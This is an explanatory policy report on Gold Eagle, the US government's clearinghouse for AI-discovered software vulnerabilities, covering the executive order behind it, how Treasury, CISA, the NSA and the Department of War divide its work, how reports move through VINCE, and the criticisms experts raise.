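# Why Treasury, CISA, the NSA and the Department of War share the running of Gold Eagle

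## What Gold Eagle is and which agencies handle federal cybersecurity

Gold Eagle is the United States government's clearinghouse for reports of security flaws in software, many of which people now find with artificial intelligence (AI). It collects reports, checks that the flaws are real, ranks them by danger and sends them to those who can fix the software. President Donald Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026, in Executive Order 14409 ("the June order"), and the White House announced it on 14 July. The Department of the Treasury leads it. The Department of Homeland Security takes part through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the June order brings in the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA).

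Companies join Gold Eagle voluntarily. At the launch, the White House declined to name them and described them only as open-source software partners and critical infrastructure companies, according to Egypt Independent's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026), a reprint of a CNN report. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order anyone to make them. It received no new powers or money. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) says it runs on the government's "existing authorities and resources."

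Treasury is an odd choice of leader because it is a finance ministry, and the country has had a civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, since 2018. Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, raised this point soon after Trump signed the order. Their *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that much of the government's cyber expertise is in offices that have only a consulting role under the order. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the software security firm Corridor, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that Congress gave this kind of work to CISA, and that the government should restaff CISA instead of building something new.

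Treasury's role in day-to-day leadership is less clear. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reported at the launch that Treasury would manage the clearinghouse, but SC Media noted that the administration had not said which agency would oversee daily operations. A month later, CISA said in a fact sheet that it was helping to run Gold Eagle. CISA also described Gold Eagle as "a software capability" for sorting reports, which is much narrower than the government-wide effort the White House had announced in July.

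### Flaws, patches and disclosure

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls, had one for 27 years that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it just by connecting. An exploit is the code or method that takes advantage of such a flaw. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and OpenBSD now has one. But a patch protects only the machines that have it installed, so an old flaw can still cause harm long after the patch is released.

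A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. *Project Glasswing* (2026), which describes what researchers at the AI company Anthropic found with a new model, gives an example from FFmpeg, software that many programs use to process video. FFmpeg had a zero-day for 16 years in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

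In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a zero-day tells the software's maker privately, so that a patch exists before the flaw becomes public. Anthropic did this with the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws. For many others that still had no patch, it published only a cryptographic hash of the details, which is a short string of characters computed from the text. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but lets Anthropic prove later that it had the full description on that date. Federal agencies also favour coordinated disclosure. The day after Gold Eagle's launch, CISA, joined by the NSA and bodies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, published the guide *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026).

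Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure would endanger a country's safety, health or economy. The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators. Few of these have a large security staff, and some run specialised industrial systems that are hard to patch.

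Much of this infrastructure depends on open-source software, which is code that anyone may read, use and change. Many commercial products contain it, but few of their makers document where. In 2021, a flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging tool, left hundreds of millions of devices open to attack. CISA, private companies and others spent months finding and fixing the affected products, according to CyberScoop. Often only a few people maintain this kind of code. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94 percent of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90 percent of the code added in a year.

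### Mythos, Glasswing and Daybreak

The Log4j problem was a single serious flaw present in a huge number of places. In 2026, the number of flaws also became a problem.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Within a few weeks the company had used it to find thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. In nearly all the cases Anthropic later described in detail, the model had worked without human steering. It chained together several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

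Anthropic kept the model from general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Early access would let defenders search their own code for flaws before attackers had a comparable tool, though Anthropic expected that head start to be short.

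OpenAI followed in May with a similar programme, Daybreak. According to CyberScoop, it has three levels of access. Ordinary customers get GPT-5.5 with its usual safeguards. Security professionals OpenAI has vetted get the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as checking patches or analysing malicious software. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialised jobs such as authorised attempts to break into a client's systems. The first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, on 7 May, was more permissive than GPT-5.5 but hardly more capable, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

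The full version, released on 22 June, was both. It scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, while GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 percent. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack, it scored 39.5 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 25.95 percent.

The government has treated these models as both a security risk and a useful tool. In June it forced Anthropic to take Mythos and another model, Claude Fable 5, offline over security worries, then relented some weeks later. By mid-July a senior White House official had told reporters that Gold Eagle would use models like Mythos to look for vulnerabilities. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* covers both events.

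Newer models have come out since those of April and June. On 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers of access, covering Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Mythos 5.1 and later models. Glasswing's members move into one of the tiers. Security teams can now apply for this kind of tool, which in April went to about fifty organisations that Anthropic had picked, so the number of people able to produce vulnerability reports in bulk will probably keep growing.

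Repair has not kept up with discovery, and OpenAI wrote in June that patching had become the bottleneck. By then, its scanning tool, Codex Security, had checked more than 30 million code changes in over 30,000 codebases since March. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and automatic checks counted more than 500,000 as fixed. Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers can now build an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes, and the security firm Mandiant found in March that patches arrived on average seven days after exploits did.

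The argument for a clearinghouse follows from these numbers. If dozens of companies run the same few models over the same open-source library, its handful of maintainers may receive the same report dozens of times, mixed in with false alarms. A clearinghouse that merged the duplicates, threw out the false alarms and put the dangerous flaws first would save them a lot of work. Specialists accept only part of this argument. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that the worry about false alarms was "probably a bit outdated", because organisations had become much better at telling real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. The experts the outlet interviewed saw more promise in the more modest task of publicising new patches and telling operators which to install first.

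### The agencies and their ordinary work

The Treasury collects taxes, manages the government's borrowing and enforces financial sanctions. Its standing role in cybersecurity covers only financial services. As the sector risk management agency for that industry, it works with banks, insurers and markets on their security.

CISA helps defend the networks of civilian federal agencies and works with the operators of critical infrastructure. It can issue compulsory security instructions to those agencies, called binding operational directives. It also runs a coordinated disclosure programme, mainly through a reporting platform called VINCE (the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment).

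The NSA, part of the Department of War, gathers signals intelligence, or intelligence from foreign communications and electronic signals. It also defends national security systems, the networks that carry classified, military and intelligence work.

The Department of War is the Department of Defense, which has used the new name as a secondary designation since an executive order of 5 September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It runs the armed forces and protects its own very large computer networks.

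The National Cyber Director heads a White House office that Congress created in 2021. The director advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates policy across the federal government. The Senate must confirm the director, though an acting director can serve without confirmation.

### From April to November 2026

- **7 April.** Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was soon discussing the model with the heads of large financial firms.
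- **2 June.** Trump signed the June order. The White House had planned a signing ceremony with technology executives for 21 May and called it off at the last minute, according to CSIS. The order set a deadline of 2 July for forming the clearinghouse.
- **14 July.** The White House announced Gold Eagle and stated that it was already taking in and ranking vulnerabilities.
- **14 August.** CISA published its fact sheet. It presented Gold Eagle as an addition to VINCE and a supplement to the work that companies and researchers already do, as Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, reported.
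- **19 to 23 November.** Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director who had presented Gold Eagle to the press, left his post, and Trump chose a successor.

Accounts of the November change differ. Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the exit was amicable, that Cairncross did not want to serve another two years, and that he left in time for the Senate to confirm a successor before Democrats took control of it in January. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, relayed reports that Trump's aide Stephen Miller had pushed for the departure, arguing that Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job.

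On 19 November, Trump chose a replacement from the Department of War, naming its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, to lead the office (White House, *President Trump Taps Pentagon Cyber Chief Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director*, 2026). Davies was at first to serve only as acting director, but four days later a White House official said Trump would nominate Davies for the permanent post (Matishak, *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar*, 2026). Until the Senate votes, the acting director is Jay Clayton, who also remains Director of National Intelligence (Isenstadt and Curi, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*, 2026).

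## What the executive order gives each department to do

One sentence in section 2(d) of the June order created the clearinghouse. It gave the Secretary of the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse, in consultation with three other officials and with voluntary help from industry, and listed its tasks. It did not mention a budget, a staff or a director.

### Section 2(d), phrase by phrase

Under the order, the Treasury Secretary "shall form" the clearinghouse by 2 July. In legal drafting "shall" creates a duty, so Scott Bessent could not decline or miss the deadline. The White House announced Gold Eagle twelve days after the deadline but did not say when Treasury had formed it.

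Section 2(d) of the order specifies who must set up the clearinghouse but not who must operate it afterwards. Section 3, on testing AI models, requires agencies to "develop and maintain" a process, while section 2(d) has no verb like "maintain". Treasury could therefore hand the daily work to CISA without departing from the text.

"In consultation with" means that Bessent must ask the National Cyber Director, the Secretary of War and the Secretary of Homeland Security for their views but need not follow them. Drafters who want to give an agency a veto usually write "with the concurrence of", but the order never uses that phrase. For some other tasks the order uses "in coordination with", which normally implies closer joint work, but it defines neither term. It also has no procedure for handling an objection from a consulted official.

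The Secretary of War takes part through the director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security through the director of CISA. "Through" identifies which part of the department does the work, so the Pentagon's advice to Treasury should come from the NSA rather than, say, the staff who run the military's own networks. The secretaries remain formally responsible and can overrule the agency heads.

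The clearinghouse works "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure". Section 2(d) leaves out open-source maintainers, although much of the code in question is theirs. By July the White House was listing open-source partners first among the system's builders.

The sentence is best read as instructing Treasury to form the clearinghouse and to consult the other officials it names. In Section 3, where the drafters wanted three joint leads, they named all three secretaries before the words "in consultation with". The Congressional Research Service puts the lead agency first for each task, and it puts Treasury first for the clearinghouse. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also treats Treasury as the department instructed and the others as consulted. But the commas also allow a reading in which the list of consulted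 officials ends with the National Cyber Director and the three secretaries form the clearinghouse together. This ambiguity may explain why some later accounts have two or three departments receiving the instruction.

### The work the order lists

The clearinghouse must first coordinate and "deconflict" scanning, which means keeping several teams from searching the same software while other software goes unchecked. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the government wants to spread bug hunters and their AI tools over as much software as possible. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, told the outlet that this can work only for researchers who join, because others will keep scanning whatever they like and reporting directly to maintainers. She thought it was more realistic to aim to keep government agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

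The next task is to discover and validate vulnerabilities, so the clearinghouse should look for flaws itself as well as check other people's reports. A senior White House official told reporters in July that engineers from industry and government were ranking and fixing the flaws, according to The Record. The official did not say which agencies had supplied the government engineers.

Last, the clearinghouse must coordinate and prioritise repairs and patch distribution. Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, told Cybersecurity Dive that informing people about a flaw and what they can do about it is "a really important role for the government."

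CISA's August fact sheet defines Gold Eagle more narrowly, leaving out the search for new flaws. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, adds another function, getting validated information to software vendors, operators and federal agencies faster. The order assigns all of this work to the clearinghouse without dividing it among the agencies.

### Who leads and who is consulted

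Sections 2 and 3 also assign several other tasks. The table below follows the text in the Federal Register. OMB is the White House Office of Management and Budget, and NIST is the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology.

| Section | Task | Who must act | Who else takes part | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Prioritise the defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | Nobody named | 2 July |
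| 2(b) | Prioritise the defence of the Department of War's systems | Secretary of War | Nobody named | 2 July |
| 2(c) | Issue binding operational directives and guidance to protect civilian federal systems and widen access to defensive tools | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Consulted: OMB director, national security adviser, National Cyber Director | 2 July |
| 2(d) | Form the clearinghouse | Secretary of the Treasury | Consulted: National Cyber Director; Secretary of War, through the NSA; Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | 2 July |
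| 2(e) | Look for grant money for AI tools that detect vulnerabilities | OMB director | Coordinating: National Cyber Director, CISA director | 2 July |
| 2(f) | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Nobody named | 1 August |
| 3(a) | Develop and maintain classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities | Secretary of the Treasury; Secretary of War, through the NSA; Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Consulted: White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; president's science adviser; Secretary of Commerce, through NIST | 1 August |
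| 3(a) | Decide the threshold for a covered frontier model | NSA director | Consulted: National Cyber Director, president's science adviser, CISA director, others from the Department of War | 1 August |
| 3(b) | Design a voluntary framework for early government access to covered frontier models | Secretary of the Treasury; Secretary of War, through the NSA; Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Consulted: White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; president's science adviser; Secretary of Commerce, through NIST | 1 August |

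The order gave CISA a part in all six tasks that involve more than one agency, and CISA leads or shares the lead in three. Treasury has a part in three of the six and leads or shares the lead in each. But the order made CISA an adviser on the clearinghouse, which most resembles CISA's existing work.

The lead roles also carry different amounts of authority. CISA can issue binding operational directives in its role. Wiley Rein says the directive CISA issued after the June order encouraged agencies to fix flaws based on how exploitable and risky they are. SC Media noted that CISA also revised its repair deadlines, which now range from three days for high-risk flaws to 60 days for minor ones.

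If Gold Eagle ranks a flaw as urgent, CISA can set a deadline for civilian agencies to fix it, and the Secretary of War can do the same for military networks. Section 2(d) gives Treasury no comparable power. As a civilian department, Treasury must follow CISA's directives on its own systems.

Treasury and two other departments build the tests together, but the NSA director alone sets the threshold for covered frontier models. The director must consult others about the threshold, though not Treasury.

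The access framework in section 3(b) is voluntary, like the clearinghouse. Developers may ask the government whether a model they are building counts as a covered frontier model. They may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with it to choose those partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licence for new models. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order leaves the proper roles unclear for some technical work, including the tests.

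### What section 5 leaves unchanged

The general provisions in section 5 limit what Treasury gained. Most executive orders end with similar provisions.

Section 5(a) preserves the authority that the law already gives each department and agency. An executive order can tell officials how to use powers that Congress has granted, but it cannot add to those powers or move them between departments. CISA therefore kept its existing powers, including its authority under 6 U.S.C. 659(n), which covers coordinated disclosure. Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves CISA CVD Program ICR* (2026) reported that CISA cited this provision as authority for its disclosure work in a filing that OMB approved in February 2026. CISA could continue to take reports and pass them to software makers even if Treasury closed the clearinghouse.

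Section 5(b) makes the order "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Treasury may spend only money that Congress has provided. The only cost the order assigns by name is its own publication, which the Department of War pays for.

Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States or its agencies. A company could not sue under the order if the clearinghouse mishandled its report. CISA and the NSA could not use the order in court to make Treasury consult them, and would have to take a complaint to the White House.

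### Later accounts of who runs Gold Eagle

The White House named no lead agency in its July release. It wrote that the White House, Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security through CISA, and the Department of War had "worked closely with industry partners". None of the four officials quoted said who was in charge. Bessent spoke mainly about protecting banks and the financial system, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth promised "a wartime footing". The White House credited open-source partners and infrastructure companies, rather than an agency, with building the system.

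The release does not mention the NSA. The White House kept the phrase "through CISA" but dropped the matching phrase about the NSA, and wrote only "the Department of War". This is weak evidence that the NSA had no part. The order addresses the Secretary of War, so a press release could name only the department, and officials have other reasons to say little about an intelligence service. Still, the release does not prove that the NSA was doing anything for Gold Eagle in July.

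Reporters were more definite about Treasury's role. CyberScoop reported that Treasury managed Gold Eagle, and The Record described it as "housed in" Treasury with support from the other agencies. ClearanceJobs' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cyber Initiative to Counter Emerging Threats* (2026) said Treasury oversaw it. But CDO Magazine reported that the White House was leading the initiative in partnership with the three departments.

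SC Media's summary of a report by the news site Nextgov says the administration had named no agency to run daily operations. Most of these accounts are compatible with that, because a department can house and oversee a programme while someone else does the routine work. CDO Magazine's version is harder to reconcile with the order, under which the National Cyber Director, the White House official most involved, is only consulted. That version may reflect the July release, which lists the White House first.

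In August, coverage of Gold Eagle began to name CISA before Treasury. After CISA published a fact sheet saying it helped run the clearinghouse, Jamison wrote that CISA had launched Gold Eagle in collaboration with Treasury. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* named CISA first too. Jamison also described the June order as directing Treasury and CISA together to set up the clearinghouse, which is not the best reading of section 2(d). The change in emphasis probably reflects who made the announcement more than any transfer of control. In September Wiley Rein listed Treasury, CISA and the Department of War together as the managers.

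Gold Eagle's technology gives some independent evidence of why the departments share the programme. Treasury leads Gold Eagle, but the programme depends on VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and sends selected reports there. The CERT Coordination Center's *VINCE* page names CISA as the platform's sponsor, while K&L Gates says the Department of War sponsors the institute as a whole. The institute is a federally funded research and development centre, an independent organisation that does long-term work for a government sponsor and can take work from other agencies only under limited conditions. K&L Gates therefore asks what legal route Treasury can use to give the institute work.

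CISA was also due to take closer control of its own disclosure work. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*, CISA planned to launch a new platform, VINCE-NT, on 17 September and manage all its cases there directly. From 17 November, anyone reporting a vulnerability to CISA would have to use the platform.

Treasury and CISA can fairly be described as running Gold Eagle jointly. Treasury was required to create the clearinghouse and has the better claim to lead it, while CISA helps operate it and handles the disclosure cases that result. The description fits the Department of War less well. Two law firms list it among the departments managing or implementing Gold Eagle, but its sponsorship of the institute is a general arrangement and does not show that it directs the clearinghouse. The order gives the NSA only a right to be consulted.

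## How a vulnerability report moves through the clearinghouse

Gold Eagle adds a sorting stage to a disclosure system that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute was already running. The institute has documented that system in some detail, but the government has only outlined the new stage.

### VINCE and CERT/CC before Gold Eagle

Since 1988 the institute's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has put people who find flaws in touch with the companies that must fix them. According to K&L Gates, it worked by email until 2020, when it moved to VINCE. VINCE is a website where the finder, the software's makers and a coordinator can discuss an unpublished flaw. A coordinator helps most when the finder cannot reach the maker, or when one flaw affects many companies' products.

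The finder starts by filling in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, which asks for the affected product and version, a technical description and the conditions an attacker would need. Finders may use a pseudonym. According to CERT/CC's *Submitting a case*, they then receive a tracking number, and the report stays "Pending" until coordinators accept it. CERT/CC promises a response within three days in its *General Policy Questions*, but a response doesn't mean the case has been accepted. The software's maker needs a VINCE account to see the report.

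CISA's sponsorship of VINCE overlaps with the Department of War's sponsorship of the institute. CERT/CC says in a funding note on its disclosure research that CISA paid part of the cost under Carnegie Mellon's contract to operate the institute.

Like CERT/CC, coordinators at Idaho National Laboratory used VINCE. The laboratory, an Energy Department research centre, supports CISA's own disclosure work. *Insights into the CVD Process*, by team leader Kendall Bean (2026), describes the team's routine. Analysts receive reports from finders and makers, and collect others from public sources and CISA's own analysis. They check that each flaw is new, open a case and connect the finder with the maker.

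CISA and CERT/CC now have separate platforms because CISA launched VINCE-NT on schedule (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). VINCE-NT replaces VINCE only for CISA's cases, although French describes it as a replacement for VINCE. CERT/CC kept the old portal open for people who want its help.

### What the new software does

CISA's August fact sheet describes software that takes in AI-enabled vulnerability reports in bulk, validates them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE, according to Jamison. Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* quotes CISA telling people making ordinary reports to "continue to use VINCE". CISA also promised new tools around VINCE and called Gold Eagle an additional source of reports, according to GovCIO Media.

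Accounts differ on whether Gold Eagle is separate from VINCE. K&L Gates describes a separate platform that collects AI-generated reports and passes selected ones to VINCE. But Paul Ruggiero, an editor at the institute, told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would take in the reports, rank them with automation and AI, and deliver them to CERT/CC. According to The Record, Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, said at the launch that the institute had helped build an "intake portion" and that VINCE was the hub for coordination. The most likely explanation is that reports pass through a new sorting tool before reaching VINCE, and that Ruggiero counted this tool as part of VINCE.

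CISA published the fact sheet a month before it launched VINCE-NT. The government has not said which platform Gold Eagle feeds now. The platform could determine whether CERT/CC's coordinators or CISA's analysts handle a case.

### One flaw from discovery to patch

Two volunteers maintain libframe, a hypothetical open-source library that reads image files. Hospital scanners, banking apps and water plant control screens contain copies of it. A malformed image can make libframe write data outside the memory set aside for the picture, which lets an attacker run code on the machine.

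Security staff at a bank find the flaw by running an AI model over the library. A government search using Mythos or a similar model could also have found it. Officials have not said which agency runs those models, which software they search first, or how Gold Eagle keeps other teams from searching the same code.

The bank must then choose where to send its report. At the launch, Cybersecurity Dive wrote that anyone could report vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle through VINCE. Organisations can also apply to take part directly. In *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing centre, gave its members a Homeland Security email address for applications. The government has published neither the conditions for joining nor the format for bulk reports. In late July, K&L Gates found no guidance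 on how the clearinghouse would keep submissions confidential.

Suppose a bank, an insurer and a researcher in Poland report the same flaw in the same week. The bank names the faulty function, the insurer sends an image that crashes the program, and the researcher describes only the effect. Gold Eagle's software has to identify all three as reports of the same flaw. CISA has not explained how the software compares reports or how often it makes mistakes. If it merged reports of two different flaws, the volunteers might patch one and never hear of the other.

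The next step is to confirm that the flaw is real, for example by opening the insurer's image with the current version of libframe and checking what happens in memory. CISA assigns validation to the software. The software may do the first check while the engineers from industry and government handle the harder work, but officials have not described how the work is divided. They also have not disclosed how many engineers there are or whether a person reads every report before it moves on.

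The libframe flaw should rank high, because the library is in many products and an attack needs only an image file. CERT/CC and CISA already share a ranking method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. Analysts answer questions about a flaw, such as whether anyone is already exploiting it, and use the answers rather than a score to decide how urgently to act. The government has not said whether Gold Eagle uses this method, or whether a flaw that threatens banks gets extra weight because Treasury leads the programme.

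If the report qualifies for coordinated disclosure, it becomes a case. According to Ruggiero, it goes to CERT/CC, where a coordinator reads it and decides whether to pursue it. Officials have not disclosed what share of reports get this far or what happens to the rest. A separate review process determines whether the NSA could keep such a flaw for its own operations. In *After the Flood*, Daniel (2026) says the government should change that process.

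The coordinator contacts the two volunteers privately, passes on the crashing image and discusses when to publish. The volunteers write a patch or review one that Gold Eagle's engineers offer, which they are free to reject. The coordinator may also involve companies whose products contain libframe, so they can prepare their own updates before the flaw becomes public. The government has set no public time limit for Gold Eagle cases. K&L Gates expects conflicts over timing with companies that already run disclosure programmes.

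Once the volunteers release the patch, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, so operators need a warning quickly. CISA can publish an advisory, and VINCE-NT automates part of that work. WaterISAC, which takes part in Gold Eagle, has said it will share useful information with its members. A water plant that cannot install the patch immediately might block image files from outside or disconnect the control screen from other networks. In July Gold Eagle's administrators were still building a system to distribute information about flaws without leaks, and they have not announced that it is finished.

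### Objections to the design

Katie Moussouris, the Luta Security chief executive, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC does not have the money for enough analysts to run a programme of this size. The outlet warned that reports could wait weeks or months for review. CISA's answer is automation, which should help with duplicates and false alarms but does less for the later work of reaching maintainers, settling a publication date and bringing in other affected companies. Faster sorting could lengthen the queue at that point, because more valid cases would reach the same number of coordinators. Moussouris advised choosing a limited set of software and building capacity deliberately.

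Long queues would also make the clearinghouse more attractive to attackers. Moussouris called a central collection of unpatched flaws "a juicy target", because a single break-in could yield flaws in more than a thousand projects and companies. The tracking site vuln.today lists seven flaws in VINCE itself, including one from 2026 that let outsiders forge email senders and create or change tickets. Another, from 2024, exposed information about users to other people with accounts. Both had medium severity ratings.

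Two points partly answer this worry. CERT/CC held unpatched flaws long before Gold Eagle, and K&L Gates argues that the institute's legal structure makes it suitable for guarding sensitive data, since the institute must stay independent and generally may not compete with private companies. These rules reduce the risk that the institute will misuse a report, but they do little to stop a hacker. Gold Eagle probably increases the danger if it gathers many more flaws than CERT/CC held. Faster patching would reduce the danger, since a stolen report loses much of its value once operators install the fix.

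Another objection is that most reports will never reach the clearinghouse, because participation is voluntary and finders usually go straight to the maintainers. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard expects people to use it only when a flaw "needs national coordination." Companies may also withhold reports because the government has said little about their legal protection. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media that companies might be especially hesitant to report a flaw that has no fix. Moussouris added that Treasury lacks the long relationships with researchers that CERT/CC and CISA have.

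Low participation would hurt the coordination of scanning more than the publicising of patches. If the bank had reported the libframe flaw directly to the two volunteers, the clearinghouse could still have publicised their patch and helped water plants and hospitals apply it. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, told GovCIO Media that sharing information would especially help small operators, such as local governments, that cannot find flaws themselves.

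The hardest objection to answer is that the shortage is in fixing vulnerabilities, not finding them. Analysts raised it at the launch, according to *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026). A commentator told ClearanceJobs that coordination would not supply the engineers or the scheduled downtime that operators need to install fixes. Gold Eagle's engineers could write some patches, but they cannot shut down a hospital scanner to update it.

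The government's main response has been to rank flaws more strictly. CISA's June directive to civilian agencies, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, also lets them put off less urgent repairs (CISA, 2026). In August CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization". CISA then set 28 September as the end date for its weekly vulnerability bulletin, a decision that Kovacs (2026) links to the directive in *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*. Ranking helps a utility with one free engineer decide what that engineer should do this week, but it doesn't add staff, and a low-ranked flaw can become dangerous later if someone builds an exploit for it.

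### Overlap with existing lists and industry projects

Several public lists and private projects already do part of this work. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives each known flaw a number, so everyone can tell which flaw an advisory concerns. The National Vulnerability Database, run by NIST, adds details such as severity. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that attackers are already using. CISA (2026) added four on 18 August, including flaws in Microsoft and Apple products. CISA also has a form for nominating others, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Debuts New Vulnerability Reporting Form*.

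| Scheme | Who runs or leads it | Where libframe's flaw would fit |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | A network of organisations authorised to assign numbers | It would get a number, usually before or at publication |
| National Vulnerability Database | NIST | It would get an entry after publication of its CVE record |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue | CISA | It would appear only if attackers used it |
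| Akrites | Linux Foundation, with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and others | The project could help find the flaw and handle the report |
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | The project could coordinate work on the flaw |
| Athena | Chainguard, with Cisco, Cloudflare, JPMorgan Chase and others | The project could coordinate work on the flaw |

Gold Eagle overlaps little with the public lists, because it handles many flaws before publication, while the lists mainly help people deal with flaws afterwards. It should still depend on them, since checking CVE numbers can help catch duplicates and evidence that attackers are using a flaw should raise its rank. At the launch, SC Media noted that the administration had not explained how Gold Eagle would work with CISA's existing programmes. The lists are also under strain. In August NIST asked for ideas on modernising its database, and Leiserson,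 Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by proposing four structural changes to rebuild the wider CVE system.

The overlap with the industry projects is much larger because they also coordinate work on flaws, and Akrites and Athena concentrate on open-source software. Alex Stamos of Corridor told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already doing the job well and the government did not need to step in. Noah Ringler, who once led AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, questioned why the government had not put more resources into existing schemes. The government's one advantage is its knowledge of what foreign spies and criminal groups are trying to attack, which could change the order in which maintainers fix flaws. That is a better argument for sharing intelligence with Akrites or Athena than for running a rival intake system.

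Lorenc hopes the projects and the clearinghouse can agree on whom to tell about a flaw, and in what order. Otherwise, the libframe volunteers could hear about the same flaw separately from Akrites, Athena and Gold Eagle.

### Results so far

As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published any figures on Gold Eagle's work, such as how many reports it has received or how many flaws it has helped to patch. The White House gave no numbers at the launch either. The government also does not appear to have released new procedures for the clearinghouse since September. In August Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline immediately, "or nobody will ever know if this helped." The most useful baseline would be the time between report and patch for flaws that CERT/CC handled before July. A shorter time since then would be some evidence that the clearinghouse works.

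## Why Treasury was put in the lead

The administration does not appear to have published a reason for choosing Treasury. Neither the June order nor the White House's July announcement includes one. The closest to an official explanation came on 3 June, the day after Trump signed the order, when Representative Michael McCaul asked the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, why CISA was not running the clearinghouse. According to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026), Mullin replied that the biggest threats involving AI came "through financial gain". He also praised Bessent and argued that Treasury's and Homeland Security's separate legal powers worked better together than Homeland Security's would alone.

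Mullin was defending a decision that had passed over an agency in his own department, so his answer may not show how the White House made it. His point about financial gain reasonably describes cybercrime. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* (May 2026) reported that security experts and law enforcement agencies thought AI had mostly helped criminals and scammers. But a gang that locks a hospital's computers for ransom also wants money, and Treasury has no special knowledge of hospital software.

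The best-supported explanation is that Bessent took up the issue early and pushed hard, while nobody of similar rank competed for the job. Treasury's ties to the banks help explain his interest. Fear of damage to the wider economy probably contributed too, though the evidence for that is weaker.

### Bessent's response to Mythos

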